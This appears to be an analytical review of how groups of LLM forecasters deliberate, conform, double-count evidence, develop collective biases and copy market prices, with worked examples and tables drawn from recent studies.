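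*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a standard formula for this kind of exchange. Forecaster *i*'s new forecast is

*w*ᵢ₁*p*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*p*ₙ,

where *p*ⱼ is forecaster *j*'s old forecast and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that *i* gives it. Each forecaster's weights add up to 1. If the weights that each forecaster *receives* also add up to 1, the group's average can't move. If some forecasters receive more weight than others, it moves towards theirs.

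Simply averaging the members' original forecasts improves on their mean Brier score, and this gain requires no discussion. A fair test of deliberation therefore compares the revised forecasts with the average of the originals, not with a typical member's forecast.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a similar result for debates about questions with known answers. In their model, each agent keeps a tally of points for every possible answer and picks an answer with a probability proportional to its tally. It then adds a point for each answer its peers give. Suppose the right answer has six points out of ten. A peer with the same tallies gives the right answer 60% of the time, so each answer the agent hears adds an average of 0.6 points to the right answer and 0.4 to the wrong ones. The right answer's expected share therefore stays at 60%. A single debate may move the agents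 towards or away from the truth, but debate neither raises nor lowers their accuracy on average.

The proof assumes that an agent's peers share its belief on average, as copies of the same LLM would. It doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it also applies to the answer "Yes". If LLM forecasters behaved like the agents in the proof, debate would not change their average lean towards Yes.

Choi and colleagues also tested five copies of each of two small models on seven sets of questions, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

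| Model | One copy | Vote without debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

Voting without debate did best for both models. For Qwen, though, the gap between voting and two rounds of debate came entirely from simple arithmetic, where debate reduced accuracy from 99% to 76%. On the other six sets, both methods averaged 73%.

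The theory's main weakness is that its agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. An agent that can tell a good argument from a bad one should move towards the truth, as *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows with an extended version of the theory. This ability may vary between LLMs. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that debate added little to voting for Qwen2.5-3B but produced a lasting gain for the newer Qwen3-4B.

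Forecasters probably have less to gain from reading each other's work than models solving maths problems do, because an agent can't check whether a government will fall in June the way it can check each step of a peer's calculation. It can still check whether a peer has read the question correctly or found a more reliable source, so deliberation seems most likely to fix misread questions and poor sourcing.

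### What can move the average

Giving some forecasts more weight can move the group's average. If everyone in the earlier example gives the 90% forecast twice the weight of each of the others, the average rises from 60% to 67.5%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that weighting agents by confidence pushes a debate towards the right answer if the more confident agents are more often right. If confidence mostly reflects a lean towards Yes, the same weighting increases that lean. Long answers could have a similar effect if models treat an argument's length as a sign of its quality.

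In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), models had to work out how prediction-market questions had resolved. A confidence-weighted vote without discussion was right 83.4% of the time. With deliberation, accuracy was about 76%, worse than any of the models alone. The paper attributes this to confidently wrong models, which seem to have changed the minds of models that were right. The events had already happened, so the test measured how well the models read evidence rather than how well they forecast.

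Deliberation may work better if models use it only when they are unsure. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), a study of how models classify the relations between arguments, debate corrected 249 wrong answers but made 236 correct ones wrong. It corrected many more answers than it spoiled when the model was unsure of its first answer, but when the model was confident, 62% of the changes were for the worse.

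The average can also move because a minority adopts the majority's view. Suppose an event has a 40% chance and three forecasters give it 55%, 55% and 30%. Their average is about 47%, seven points too high. If the third forecaster switches to 55%, the average rises to 55% and the bias grows to 15 points.

Models give in to peers who are wrong. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open models by having them answer each question alone, then again after being told that several peers agreed on a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models abandoned a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions that asked them to recall a fact without options. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that people gave in on about 32% of trials in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, although Asch's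 task, comparing the lengths of lines, was very different.

Peers can also correct a model's mistakes, but they may mislead it more easily. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open models on seven sets of questions. Peers that agreed with each other misled initially correct models much more easily than they corrected initially wrong ones. Describing a peer as an authority made models more likely to choose its answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

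These experiments don't show that yielding is usually a mistake, because the researchers chose when the peers would be wrong. Suppose a model and seven peers each have a 70% chance of answering a two-option question correctly, and all seven peers disagree with the model. If their errors are independent, the odds that the peers are right are about 160 to 1, so the model should yield. But if the peers are copies that always give the same answer, they count as one opinion, and the odds are even. How much a model should yield therefore depends on how strongly its peers' errors are correlated, which it usually can't know during a discussion.

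The percentages don't apply directly to forecasts either. A model choosing between A and B can only keep its answer or switch, while a forecaster can move from 30% to 35%. The experiments also have no equivalent of a bias towards Yes. They make it plausible that a biased majority would pull a minority towards its bias, but we can't use them to estimate by how many percentage points.

Agreement is weaker evidence after a discussion, whatever happens to the average. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared three models that debated for twelve rounds with three that reconsidered their answers alone for as long. By the end, the debating models were together equivalent to only 1.02–1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70–2.10 for those that worked alone. Debate also led all three models to agree on a wrong answer more often.

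### Counting the same evidence more than once

Suppose an event has a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, before any news arrives. Then an article appears that is twice as likely to be published if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. This likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 6 to 7, or a 46% chance.

Three agents read the same article, which doubles the odds to 6 to 7, and each correctly forecasts 46%. They then read each other's forecasts. If each agent assumes that the other two found separate evidence, it doubles the odds twice more, to 24 to 7, and forecasts 77%. That would be right if they had read three independent articles, but they all read the same one, so the right forecast is still 46%.

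A second round makes the error worse. Each agent sees two peers at 77% and assumes that each has independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying the prior odds by 8 three times gives 99.5%. This is far above everyone's initial forecast of 46%, which couldn't happen if the agents were only averaging.

Double counting can also bias forecasts in one direction even when the news is balanced. Suppose the article could instead have been unfavourable, halving the odds. A favourable article appears in two-thirds of the cases where the event will happen and in one-third of the cases where it won't. If the event has a 30% chance, the article will be favourable 43% of the time and unfavourable 57% of the time.

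| Article | Correct forecast | Forecast after triple counting |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable (43% of cases) | 46% | 77% |
| Unfavourable (57% of cases) | 18% | 5% |
| Average over all cases | 30% | 36% |

The individual forecasts are right on average, but the group's are six points too high. For events with a 70% chance, the group's forecasts would be six points too low. Most forecasting questions resolve No, so the error in this example would usually favour Yes, and news that over-reports events would increase it.

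Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe what may be a case of double counting in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. Three copies of a model forecast whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November 2025. All three cited reports of Israeli strikes on 13 June and gave a probability of 98%. After reading each other's reasons, they gave 99.5%, 99.8% and 99.5%. The question resolved No, probably because the earlier strikes didn't count under its rules. The copies had received partly different articles, but the articles described the same event, so their agreement added little evidence. Double counting would raise the forecasts in this way, but the copies may have become more certain for some other reason.

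### Experiments on real forecasts

Schneider and Schramm tested deliberation on 202 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The groups were either mixed (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) or three copies of one of those models. For each question, an LLM condensed comments from the Metaculus site into three pieces of information. Either every member of a group received all three pieces, or each received one.

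| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | One piece each | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Mixed | All shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Copies | One piece each | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Copies | All shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Only the mixed groups with shared information improved significantly, by 0.020, or about 4% (p = 0.017). Copies of one model didn't improve. But Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for the number. If deliberation had no effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by four, which raises 0.017 to 0.068.

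The difference between mixed groups and copies is somewhat better evidence. With shared information, their changes in log loss differ by 0.040, about two and a half standard errors if the two results are independent. Most of the deterioration among copies came from Gemini, whose log loss rose by about 0.05 both with and without shared information, while GPT-5 and Claude barely changed. The tests on copies could have missed a modest gain, because they could reliably detect only changes of about 0.04 with shared information and 0.06 without it.

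The use of medians could also explain the improvement. In the earlier example, the median of 40%, 50% and 90% is 50%. If all three forecasters move to the average, the median becomes 60%, but averaging the original forecasts would have given the same result without any discussion. Mixed groups probably disagree more than copies do, so this effect would matter more for them. Comparing the revised forecasts with the mean of the originals would show how much of the gain came from discussion.

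The experiment couldn't test whether deliberation helps models share what they know. The extra information didn't significantly improve the models' forecasts even before they deliberated, so there may have been little worth sharing.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also found that deliberation helped mixed groups. They used three small, inexpensive models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) without access to search. The models forecast the 12 group winners and 32 knockout matches of the 2026 football World Cup before each round began. The average of four group forecasts was more accurate than the average of 12 independent forecasts on 31 of the 44 events (p = 0.0016). The paper also reports p-values as small as 10⁻⁸¹, but these come from comparing thousands of resamples of the same data, so they greatly exaggerate the evidence.

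Gemini alone did better than the deliberating groups. It also beat them at estimating the number of disks in a jar from photographs, and Claude beat them at predicting which research papers a conference would accept. Copies of one model gained nothing from deliberating on either of those two tasks, and the researchers didn't test copies on the World Cup. One explanation for all these results is that discussion shifts weight towards the best-informed member. A mixed group usually has one, but three copies of the same model are equally well informed. If this explanation holds, the gain from deliberating would depend on the best-informed member being persuasive as well as right.

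The World Cup result may also reflect a change in confidence. The researchers scored the probability that each forecast gave to the betting market's favourite, and favourites won 35 of the 44 events (80%). If the independent forecasts gave favourites less than 80% on average, a discussion that only made the models more confident in favourites would have improved their scores. The paper reports only squared errors, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

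### Giving each forecaster different evidence

Double counting is less of a problem if forecasters have separate evidence. Li and colleagues tested this with three copies of GPT-5.4-mini on 375 Polymarket questions that resolved from September 2025 onwards, using up to 30 short extracts from web pages for each question. All three agents received the most relevant half of the extracts, and the system divided the rest so that each agent had some that the others didn't. Each agent gave a probability with reasons, read the others' answers, and gave a second probability. The final forecast was a weighted average that favoured confident agents.

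Li and colleagues justify the design with a formula for the correlation between two agents' errors. If *h* is the share of evidence that everyone sees, and public and private evidence produce equally large errors, the correlation is

*h*²/(*h*² + (1 − *h*)²).

It falls from 1 when everyone sees all the evidence to 0.5 when half the evidence is private. The formula assumes that all errors come from the evidence. Three copies of one model also share the errors that the model learned in training, and dividing the articles among them doesn't remove those errors.

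| Arrangement | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Divided evidence, two rounds, confident agents favoured | 0.178 |
| The same, with a third round | 0.196 |
| The same, without deliberation | 0.206 |
| The same, but agents exchange forecasts without reasons | 0.211 |
| Shared evidence, two rounds, confident agents favoured | 0.193 |
| Divided evidence, two rounds, equal weights | 0.196 |
| Shared evidence, two rounds, equal weights | 0.202 |

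The full method scored best, but dividing the evidence improved the score by only 0.015 when confident agents had more weight and by 0.006 when all agents had equal weight. These differences are at most suggestive, because results varied from run to run. Over three runs with GPT-5.4-mini, the full method averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so its score of 0.178 was unusually good. The case for exchanging reasons is stronger, because deliberation with divided evidence improved DeepSeek-V3.2's average score from 0.184 to 0.163, several times the variation between runs.

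Weighting forecasts by confidence is risky. An agent's weight is the absolute value of its log odds, so a forecast of 50% gets no weight. If two agents forecast 50% and one forecasts 90%, the group's forecast is 90%, compared with 63% for a plain average. Confident forecasts were more accurate in this test, but if a model leans strongly towards Yes, the same rule could make the group's lean much larger than the average member's.

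At least one answer also leaked into the test. In the paper's main example, about whether investors would commit over $1.8 billion to a cryptocurrency sale, one agent cited a Polymarket page showing that the question had resolved No. Another agent then cut its forecast from 86% to 11%. It attributed the change to a sales dashboard showing $1.39 billion, but a leaked answer can still spread from one agent to the others through deliberation and make deliberation look more useful than it is. Other questions depended more on reading than on forecasting. For example, agents forecasting the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum during a particular week had articles reporting prices from that same week.

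Even so, some examples show that deliberation can correct an error that averaging can't. One question was whether Google's Gemini 3.0 would be released *on* 28 November 2025. All three agents knew that it had come out on 18 November, but they read the question as asking about a release *by* the 28th and gave probabilities of 93–97%. After reading each other's reasons, all three noticed the mistake and changed to 3%, whereas averaging their original forecasts would have given about 95%. Deliberation doesn't always correct such errors. The three agents on the Iran question also seem to have misread it, but they became more certain.

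### Whether deliberation changes directional bias

No published study seems to compare the signed errors of LLM forecasters before and after deliberation. Schneider and Schramm reported log loss, Brier scores and calibration curves, and Li and colleagues reported Brier scores and accuracy.

The closest evidence concerns opinions rather than forecasts. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), groups of LLM agents rated an issue, discussed it and rated it again. Across 24 versions of the experiment, the average rating fell by 0.09 points, with a standard error of about 0.11, so there was no clear shift. But the result depended on wording, and one way of describing the agents produced an average fall of 0.44 points.

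*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) gives more reason to expect a directional effect. It gave agents different evidence and starting positions, then compared the majority view after discussion with the underlying model's answer when asked directly. The two generally matched in 65–76% of cases, and the paper concludes that discussion often moves a group towards the position its model already favoured. The match rate alone can't establish this, because some groups would have agreed with the model without discussion. If discussion does affect forecasters this way, assigning copies of a biased model to argue opposite sides may not keep the bias out of the final forecast.

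Measuring the effect on forecasts would be fairly easy. If a forecast changes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, its signed error changes by

(*p*₂ − *y*) − (*p*₁ − *y*) = *p*₂ − *p*₁.

Researchers can measure how far deliberation shifts the average signed error without waiting for questions to resolve, because the outcome *y* cancels out when they subtract the error before deliberation from the error after it. If the changes have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, 100 independent questions give a standard error of one point, while measuring the bias itself that precisely takes about 2,500 questions near even odds. Researchers need outcomes only to tell whether the shift made the bias smaller or larger.

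Such a test should include models that reconsider their forecasts alone, because a second attempt can change a forecast even without peers. Schneider and Schramm have published their data, so anyone could calculate the average shift for their 202 questions.

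## How a group of agents can acquire a bias its members lack

Groups of LLM agents can develop a bias that doesn't show up when researchers test the members one at a time. Suppose agents choose between two equally good options, A and B. If a single agent picks A 60% of the time and groups settle on A 90% of the time, interaction has strengthened the bias. If the groups usually settle on B instead, interaction has reversed the bias. If a single agent picks A and B equally often but groups nearly always settle on A, interaction has produced a bias that the members didn't show alone.

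A stronger bias is the least surprising of these results, because it doesn't require any interaction. If 25 agents each pick A with a probability of 60% and never communicate, a majority will pick A about 85% of the time. But majority voting alone can't reverse a preference, or create one when each agent is equally likely to pick either option.

### The naming game

In the naming game, a computer repeatedly picks two agents at random from a group, and each chooses a word from a list without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. The agents get no reward for agreement across the whole group, but most groups end up using a single word.

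Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with groups of 24 copies of the same model (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Before choosing, an agent saw the words and points from its last five rounds. The prompt described a game with one partner and didn't mention a group. It listed the words in random order, so their position couldn't favour either one.

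In the simplest version, the "words" were the letters Q and M. To test single agents, the researchers asked each model for a first choice 5,000 or 10,000 times, with no history. They then ran 40 groups of each model.

| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

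None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%. A small undetected preference can't explain all the results, because Llama 3's first choices leaned slightly towards Q, yet all its groups settled on M.

The evidence of bias in Claude groups is much weaker. They split 26 to 14, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if both letters were equally likely. Llama 3 groups that chose between F and J split 24 to 16, which could also easily be chance. So some groups develop a very strong bias, but others may not develop any.

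### Why testing an agent's first choice misses the bias

Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first round, 48.7% in its second and 56.3% in its third. The bias toward M appears when an agent has a mixed record to interpret. After two mismatches in which it had played M and then Q, Llama 3.1 went back to M 85% of the time. After two mismatches in which it had played Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. An unbiased agent would return to its first choice equally often in both cases. Averaged over the two histories, Llama 3.1 chose M 70% of the time.

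An agent with no history can't show this lean because it has nothing to respond to. One round of history wouldn't have been enough either, since the second-round choices leaned slightly towards Q. Once M becomes a little more common, agents match on it more often, and they almost always keep a word that has just matched, so M becomes more common still.

So the members did have a bias in how they responded to other agents. A tester could find it in a single agent by inventing histories and comparing the agent's responses to each history and its mirror image. The bias probably comes from the model's training, because the rules of the game treat Q and M identically. It may predate post-training. When the researchers gave a version of Llama 3.1 without post-training a choice between two random strings, it chose one of them 50.6% of the time in the first round and 63.0% in the second.

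Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may be repeating material about such games from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. They also object that the simulation's code makes agents keep only the word that last matched, so agreement is partly built in.

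*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) responds that the code can't explain why groups favour a particular word, because it treats all words alike. The models' knowledge of the game doesn't explain the preference either, because the theory gives no reason to choose M over Q. The data-leakage criticism weakens the claim that the models invented conventions spontaneously, but it has little bearing on the bias.

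### How a small lean takes over a large group

A simple model shows how little it takes. Suppose agents keep their word after a match. After a mismatch, each agent picks again, choosing A with a probability of 0.55 and B with a probability of 0.45. Let *x* be the share of the group using A. Two randomly chosen agents differ with a probability of 2*x*(1 − *x*). A mismatched pair has one user of A before the meeting and an average of 1.1 afterwards. If each agent has one meeting per round on average, the expected change in *x* per round is

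0.10*x*(1 − *x*).

This is positive until everyone uses the same word. In a group that starts evenly split, about 73% of agents will use A after ten rounds and 88% after twenty. Asking every agent for its first choice would measure only the starting value of *x*, which is 50%, and not the 0.55.

Luck can still decide the result in a small group. If *N* agents start evenly split and mismatched agents choose independently, the probability that the group ends up on A is

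1/(1 + (0.45/0.55)^*N*).

(A mismatch moves the group one agent towards A with a probability of 0.55² and one towards B with a probability of 0.45², so this is the classic gambler's ruin problem.) The same lean can also overturn an initial preference for B, but only if the group is large enough:

| Size of group | Ends on A, if half start with A | Ends on A, if a third start with A |
|---|---|---|
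| 6 | 77% | 61% |
| 12 | 92% | 81% |
| 24 | 99% | 96% |

With only three agents, one of which starts with A, the group ends up on A 47% of the time, so B is still the more likely result.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found similar effects of group size in LLMs. They measured how likely GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B were to choose each of two words after every possible history of up to five rounds, 1,365 histories in all. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups, which took little enough compute that they could run each condition 1,000 times. The 11 word pairs included "her" and "his", and "straight" and "gay".

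All three kinds of change occurred in groups of 24. With GPT-4o and Llama, interaction strengthened a preference for "Mexican" over "American" and created one for "African" over "White". It also reversed a preference for "straight" over "gay". The direction depended on the model. Groups of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences.

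Larger groups were more predictable. The share of GPT-4o groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as group size increased. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only with six or more agents, so a developer who tested groups of four would have missed it. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

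The 1,000 runs make these figures precise, but all the runs in a condition use the same prompt, so another prompt might give different results. The researchers checked the simulation against real conversations between models for three combinations of model and words, and the results matched closely. The simulation uses only a table of how single agents respond to each history, so those responses are enough to produce the group's bias.

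### Stereotypes in small groups

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, studied a more realistic kind of discussion. Groups of four agents answered multiple-choice questions about people, such as who got drunk on an office outing. The questions gave no evidence pointing to anyone, so the right answer was always "Unknown", and the researchers counted either of the other two options as stereotyped. The agents first answered alone, then read one another's answers and reasons and revised their own for up to four turns.

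According to the paper, communication can cause up to 70% new bias, spread bias to over 80% of agents, and multiply it more than threefold. Each figure is the maximum across many settings, and the three measures count different things:

- **Emergence** is the share of conversations in which a stereotyped answer appears for the first time on a given turn. One agent is enough. If each of four agents independently had a 26% chance of giving such an answer, 70% of conversations would count.
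- **Propagation** is the share of agents that switch to a stereotyped answer someone has already given, out of those that could. It includes agents that switch from one stereotyped answer to the opposite one.
- **Amplification** is the number of agents giving stereotyped answers divided by the number at the start. An increase from one agent to three is threefold.

The paper also reports the percentage of conversations that ended with no agent giving a stereotyped answer, and the table shows it for one of the three question sets. The "rival groups" columns cover conversations in which the researchers told agents to represent the social groups that the question was about.

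| Discussion | GPT-4.1-mini, rival groups | GPT-4.1-mini, no groups | Llama 3.1 8B, rival groups | Llama 3.1 8B, no groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 86.4 | 93.1 | 49.9 | 66.0 |
| Cooperative | 84.3 | 93.1 | 40.6 | 59.6 |
| Debate | 77.6 | 92.8 | 43.8 | 64.1 |
| Competitive | 26.7 | 86.5 | 17.7 | 53.2 |

A group of four agents has four chances to give a stereotyped answer, so comparing its score with a single agent's is the wrong way to test whether communication amplifies bias. Nguyen and colleagues rely on this comparison when they interpret groups' lower scores as a sign of amplification. If four GPT-4.1-mini agents without assigned groups made errors independently, all four would avoid a stereotyped answer only 75% of the time. Cooperative groups avoided one 93.1% of the time, so discussion may have reduced the number of stereotyped answers. It would be fairer to compare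 each group's answers with the same four agents' answers before they talked.

Competitive discussion between groups hurt GPT-4.1-mini's performance. It scored 26.7%, far below the 56% that independent errors would produce. However, the competitive prompt told each agent to "advocate for your group's answer", so part of the effect comes from agents following instructions.

The evidence on dense communication is better because it compares groups of the same size. With five cooperative GPT-4o-mini agents, 81.8% of conversations ended without a stereotyped answer when every agent read all the others, compared with 86.9% when the agents formed a chain. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 70.7% and 83.9%. In a dense network, more agents read each stereotyped answer and can copy it.

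None of these measures distinguishes between the two stereotyped answers, so a group that chose each of them half the time would score as badly as one that always chose the same answer. An agent also scores well on the test by declining to guess, whereas a forecaster has to give a probability even when the evidence is poor.

### A few agents that never change their answer

A group can also acquire a bias from a small minority. In the naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues let groups settle on one letter and then fixed some agents to always play the other. In groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, one fixed agent was enough to switch everyone from Q to M, but switching them from M to Q took six. Llama 3.1 groups switched from Q to M without any fixed agents. Claude groups needed five fixed agents out of 24 in either direction, another sign that they had no strong preference. In a similar experiment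 with people, about 25% of the group had to hold out for the new choice before the rest switched.

Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, tested how agents that never change their opinion affect the others. Fifty Llama 3.2 agents discussed four policies for ten rounds, and each read the opinions and reasons of all the others. Opinions ranged from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Up to ten agents were fixed at +2, while the rest started at random at −1, 0 or +1 and could move one step per round. The table shows the average change in opinion among the agents that could move, over 15 runs.

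| Fixed agents | AI safety regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration rules | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.02 | +0.66 | +0.78 | +0.77 |
| 2 | +0.25 | +1.01 | +1.15 | +0.61 |
| 10 | +1.49 | +1.89 | +1.91 | +1.92 |

Ten fixed agents moved the others most of the way to +2. But on three of the four topics, opinions also rose without any fixed agents, so the minority's effect was smaller than the total shift. On climate, opinions shifted less with two fixed agents than with none.

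Berjawi and colleagues conclude that LLM agents are more susceptible to a minority than a standard mathematical model of opinion spread, in which ten fixed agents caused a shift of only 0.47. That comparison depends heavily on one assumption. Agents in the mathematical model always give half the weight to their original opinion, whereas the LLM agents were reminded only of their latest one. Suppose instead that each agent simply adopts the average opinion of the other 49. With ten fixed agents, the average of the rest after ten rounds would be

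2 × (1 − (39/49)¹⁰) = 1.80,

which is close to what the LLM agents did. So the minority's influence doesn't require LLMs to be unusually easy to persuade.

Averaging can't explain the shifts of 0.66 to 0.78 that occurred without fixed agents. Berjawi and colleagues attribute the shift on vaccines to a bias in the model itself. The agents began with randomly assigned opinions and may have drifted back to the answer the model would give if prompted directly. Having each agent reconsider alone for ten rounds would show whether discussion contributed.

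These results describe how opinions spread. No later event will settle whether strong agreement with vaccine mandates was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the agents became less accurate.

### Whether the same thing would happen to forecasters

The most obvious difference between forecasting and the naming game is that forecasters can all agree and still be wrong about whether an event will happen. In the naming game, any word is correct as long as everyone uses it.

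Forecasters can also compromise, whereas agents that disagree about a word continue to disagree until one word wins. A 55–45 lean between two words would carry the entire group to one of them, but the same lean between forecasts has a limited effect. Two forecasters at 40% and 60% would both move to 50% if they weighted their forecasts equally, or to 51% if they gave the higher one 55% of the weight. Either way, no disagreement would remain to push them further. In a large group whose forecasts have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, repeated meetings with the 55–45 weighting would raise the average by only about two points in total.

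A forecasting system loses that protection if its agents have to commit to Yes or No before they compare answers, as in Opper's debates about which party would win the midterms. It could also lose some of the protection of being scored against events if it rewards agreement. Suppose a developer gives each forecaster a penalty of

(*p* − *y*)² + λ(*p* − *m*)²,

where *p* is its forecast, *y* is the outcome, *m* is the average of the other forecasts and λ is the weight on agreement. A forecaster that believes the probability is *q* gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting (*q* + λ*m*)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, a belief of 40% and a group average of 60%, it would report 50%. If everyone does this, the forecasts bunch together, but their average still equals the average belief. So a reward for agreement needn't create a directional bias while outcomes also count.

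If agents are rewarded only for agreeing, any shared forecast scores as well as any other, so a small lean can decide which one the group settles on. A developer could set up such a reward by accident when questions take a year to resolve, because agreement can be measured immediately and accuracy can't. Telling agents to keep talking until they all agree creates a similar pressure.

Shared memory could recreate another part of the naming game. If agents read a log of the group's earlier forecasts before answering a new question, one agent's high forecast can influence many later ones. If the log omits outcomes, agents learn only what others said and whether they agreed, as in the naming game. Adding outcomes would at least let agents notice that the group's forecasts had been too high. An outdated forecast left in the log could act like one of Berjawi and colleagues' fixed agents, and so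 could an agent assigned to argue for one side.

Before they build a group, developers can test for bias in how a model responds to its peers. They could show the model its own forecast of 40% and a peer's forecast of 60%, and record its revised forecast. Then they could ask about the opposite event, with the model at 60% and the peer at 40%. If the model treats the two cases alike, its revised forecasts will add up to 100%. If they typically add up to 104%, each exchange leaves forecasts about two points too high, whichever way the question is worded. They should then repeat the test with a full-sized group, since some biases, like Llama's reversal, appear only above a certain size.

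## How forecasts feed back through markets, published forecasts and human users

LLM forecasters can influence each other without exchanging messages. One may read a market price that another's trades have moved, or a news story that quotes another's forecast. People also read these prices and forecasts and act on them, sometimes in ways that change the outcome. A bias can spread further this way than through a conversation, because anyone can look up a price. But people with better information also have a reason to correct a biased price, since they can profit by trading against it.

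### How an information cascade starts

In an information cascade, forecasters ignore their own evidence because earlier forecasters' choices outweigh it. Suppose forecasters take turns publicly predicting whether a government will fall this year. The odds start even, and each forecaster has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time.

Ana's evidence points to Yes, so she answers Yes. Ben's does too, and he agrees. Cleo's evidence points to No, but she can work out that Ana and Ben both had evidence for Yes. Her evidence cancels out one of theirs, which leaves a 70% chance of Yes, so she also answers Yes. Dev knows that Cleo would have answered Yes whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He and everyone after him face the same choice she did, so nobody after Ben adds any information, even though they are all behaving rationally.

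Groups like this settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. (Ana and Ben are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise their answers cancel and the next pair starts over, so the chance of error is 9/(49 + 9).) If 25 forecasters answered without hearing each other, the majority would be wrong only 2% of the time.

A cascade can also preserve a directional bias that a vote would reduce. Suppose news over-reports events, so each forecaster's evidence is misleading for 40% of the events that won't happen but only 20% of those that will. If the forecasters don't know this, a cascade will settle on Yes for 31% of the events that won't happen. A majority vote of 25 forecasters answering separately would make that mistake 15% of the time.

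The cascade depends on forecasters announcing only Yes or No. If they published probabilities, Cleo, whose evidence is for No, would give 70%. With evidence for Yes she would have given 93%, so Dev could tell which evidence she had. A market price also moves in small steps, so it can carry more information than a list of Yes-or-No answers. The risk of a cascade is greater where people see only all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether other banks have lent to a company.

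### Copying a market price

A model that repeats a market price gets the market's score, even if it has no other information about the event. ForecastBench makes this easy because the prompts for its main "tournament" leaderboard include a recent price for each market question. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. At the time, it was the best LLM on market questions, ahead of several newer models.

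Dominus measured how much the price helps by comparing 2,916 pairs of results in which the same model answered the same questions with and without it. The scores are on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Without the price, the models typically scored 51.5, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1. That improvement is much larger than the 2.4 points that the leading LLMs gained in the year to October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. But a model that repeated the price would have scored about 70.9, so the models' adjustments to the price made their forecasts worse.

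A close match with the market price doesn't prove that a model copied it. Many of the benchmark's market questions are nearly settled, and two independent forecasters may both give 1% to a very unlikely event. In some leading anonymous entries, 40–67% of forecasts are within half a point of the market price, but some of those matches would occur without copying. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

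### Whether any forecaster beats the price

In August 2026, Dominus compared the market with all 527 ForecastBench entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, Dominus subtracted the market's squared error from the entry's on every question and averaged the differences. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

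The benchmark compares forecasters with the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price in their prompts. Dominus mistakenly describes this as a comparison with the price in the prompt. On questions where both prices are known, the newer one has a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. A model that copied the price in its prompt perfectly would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the market on average, and with enough questions it would join the 442. In a rougher comparison, 69 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored above the estimated line for copying the older price. Dominus didn't test those differences for significance, so some forecasters may reliably beat the price in the prompt.

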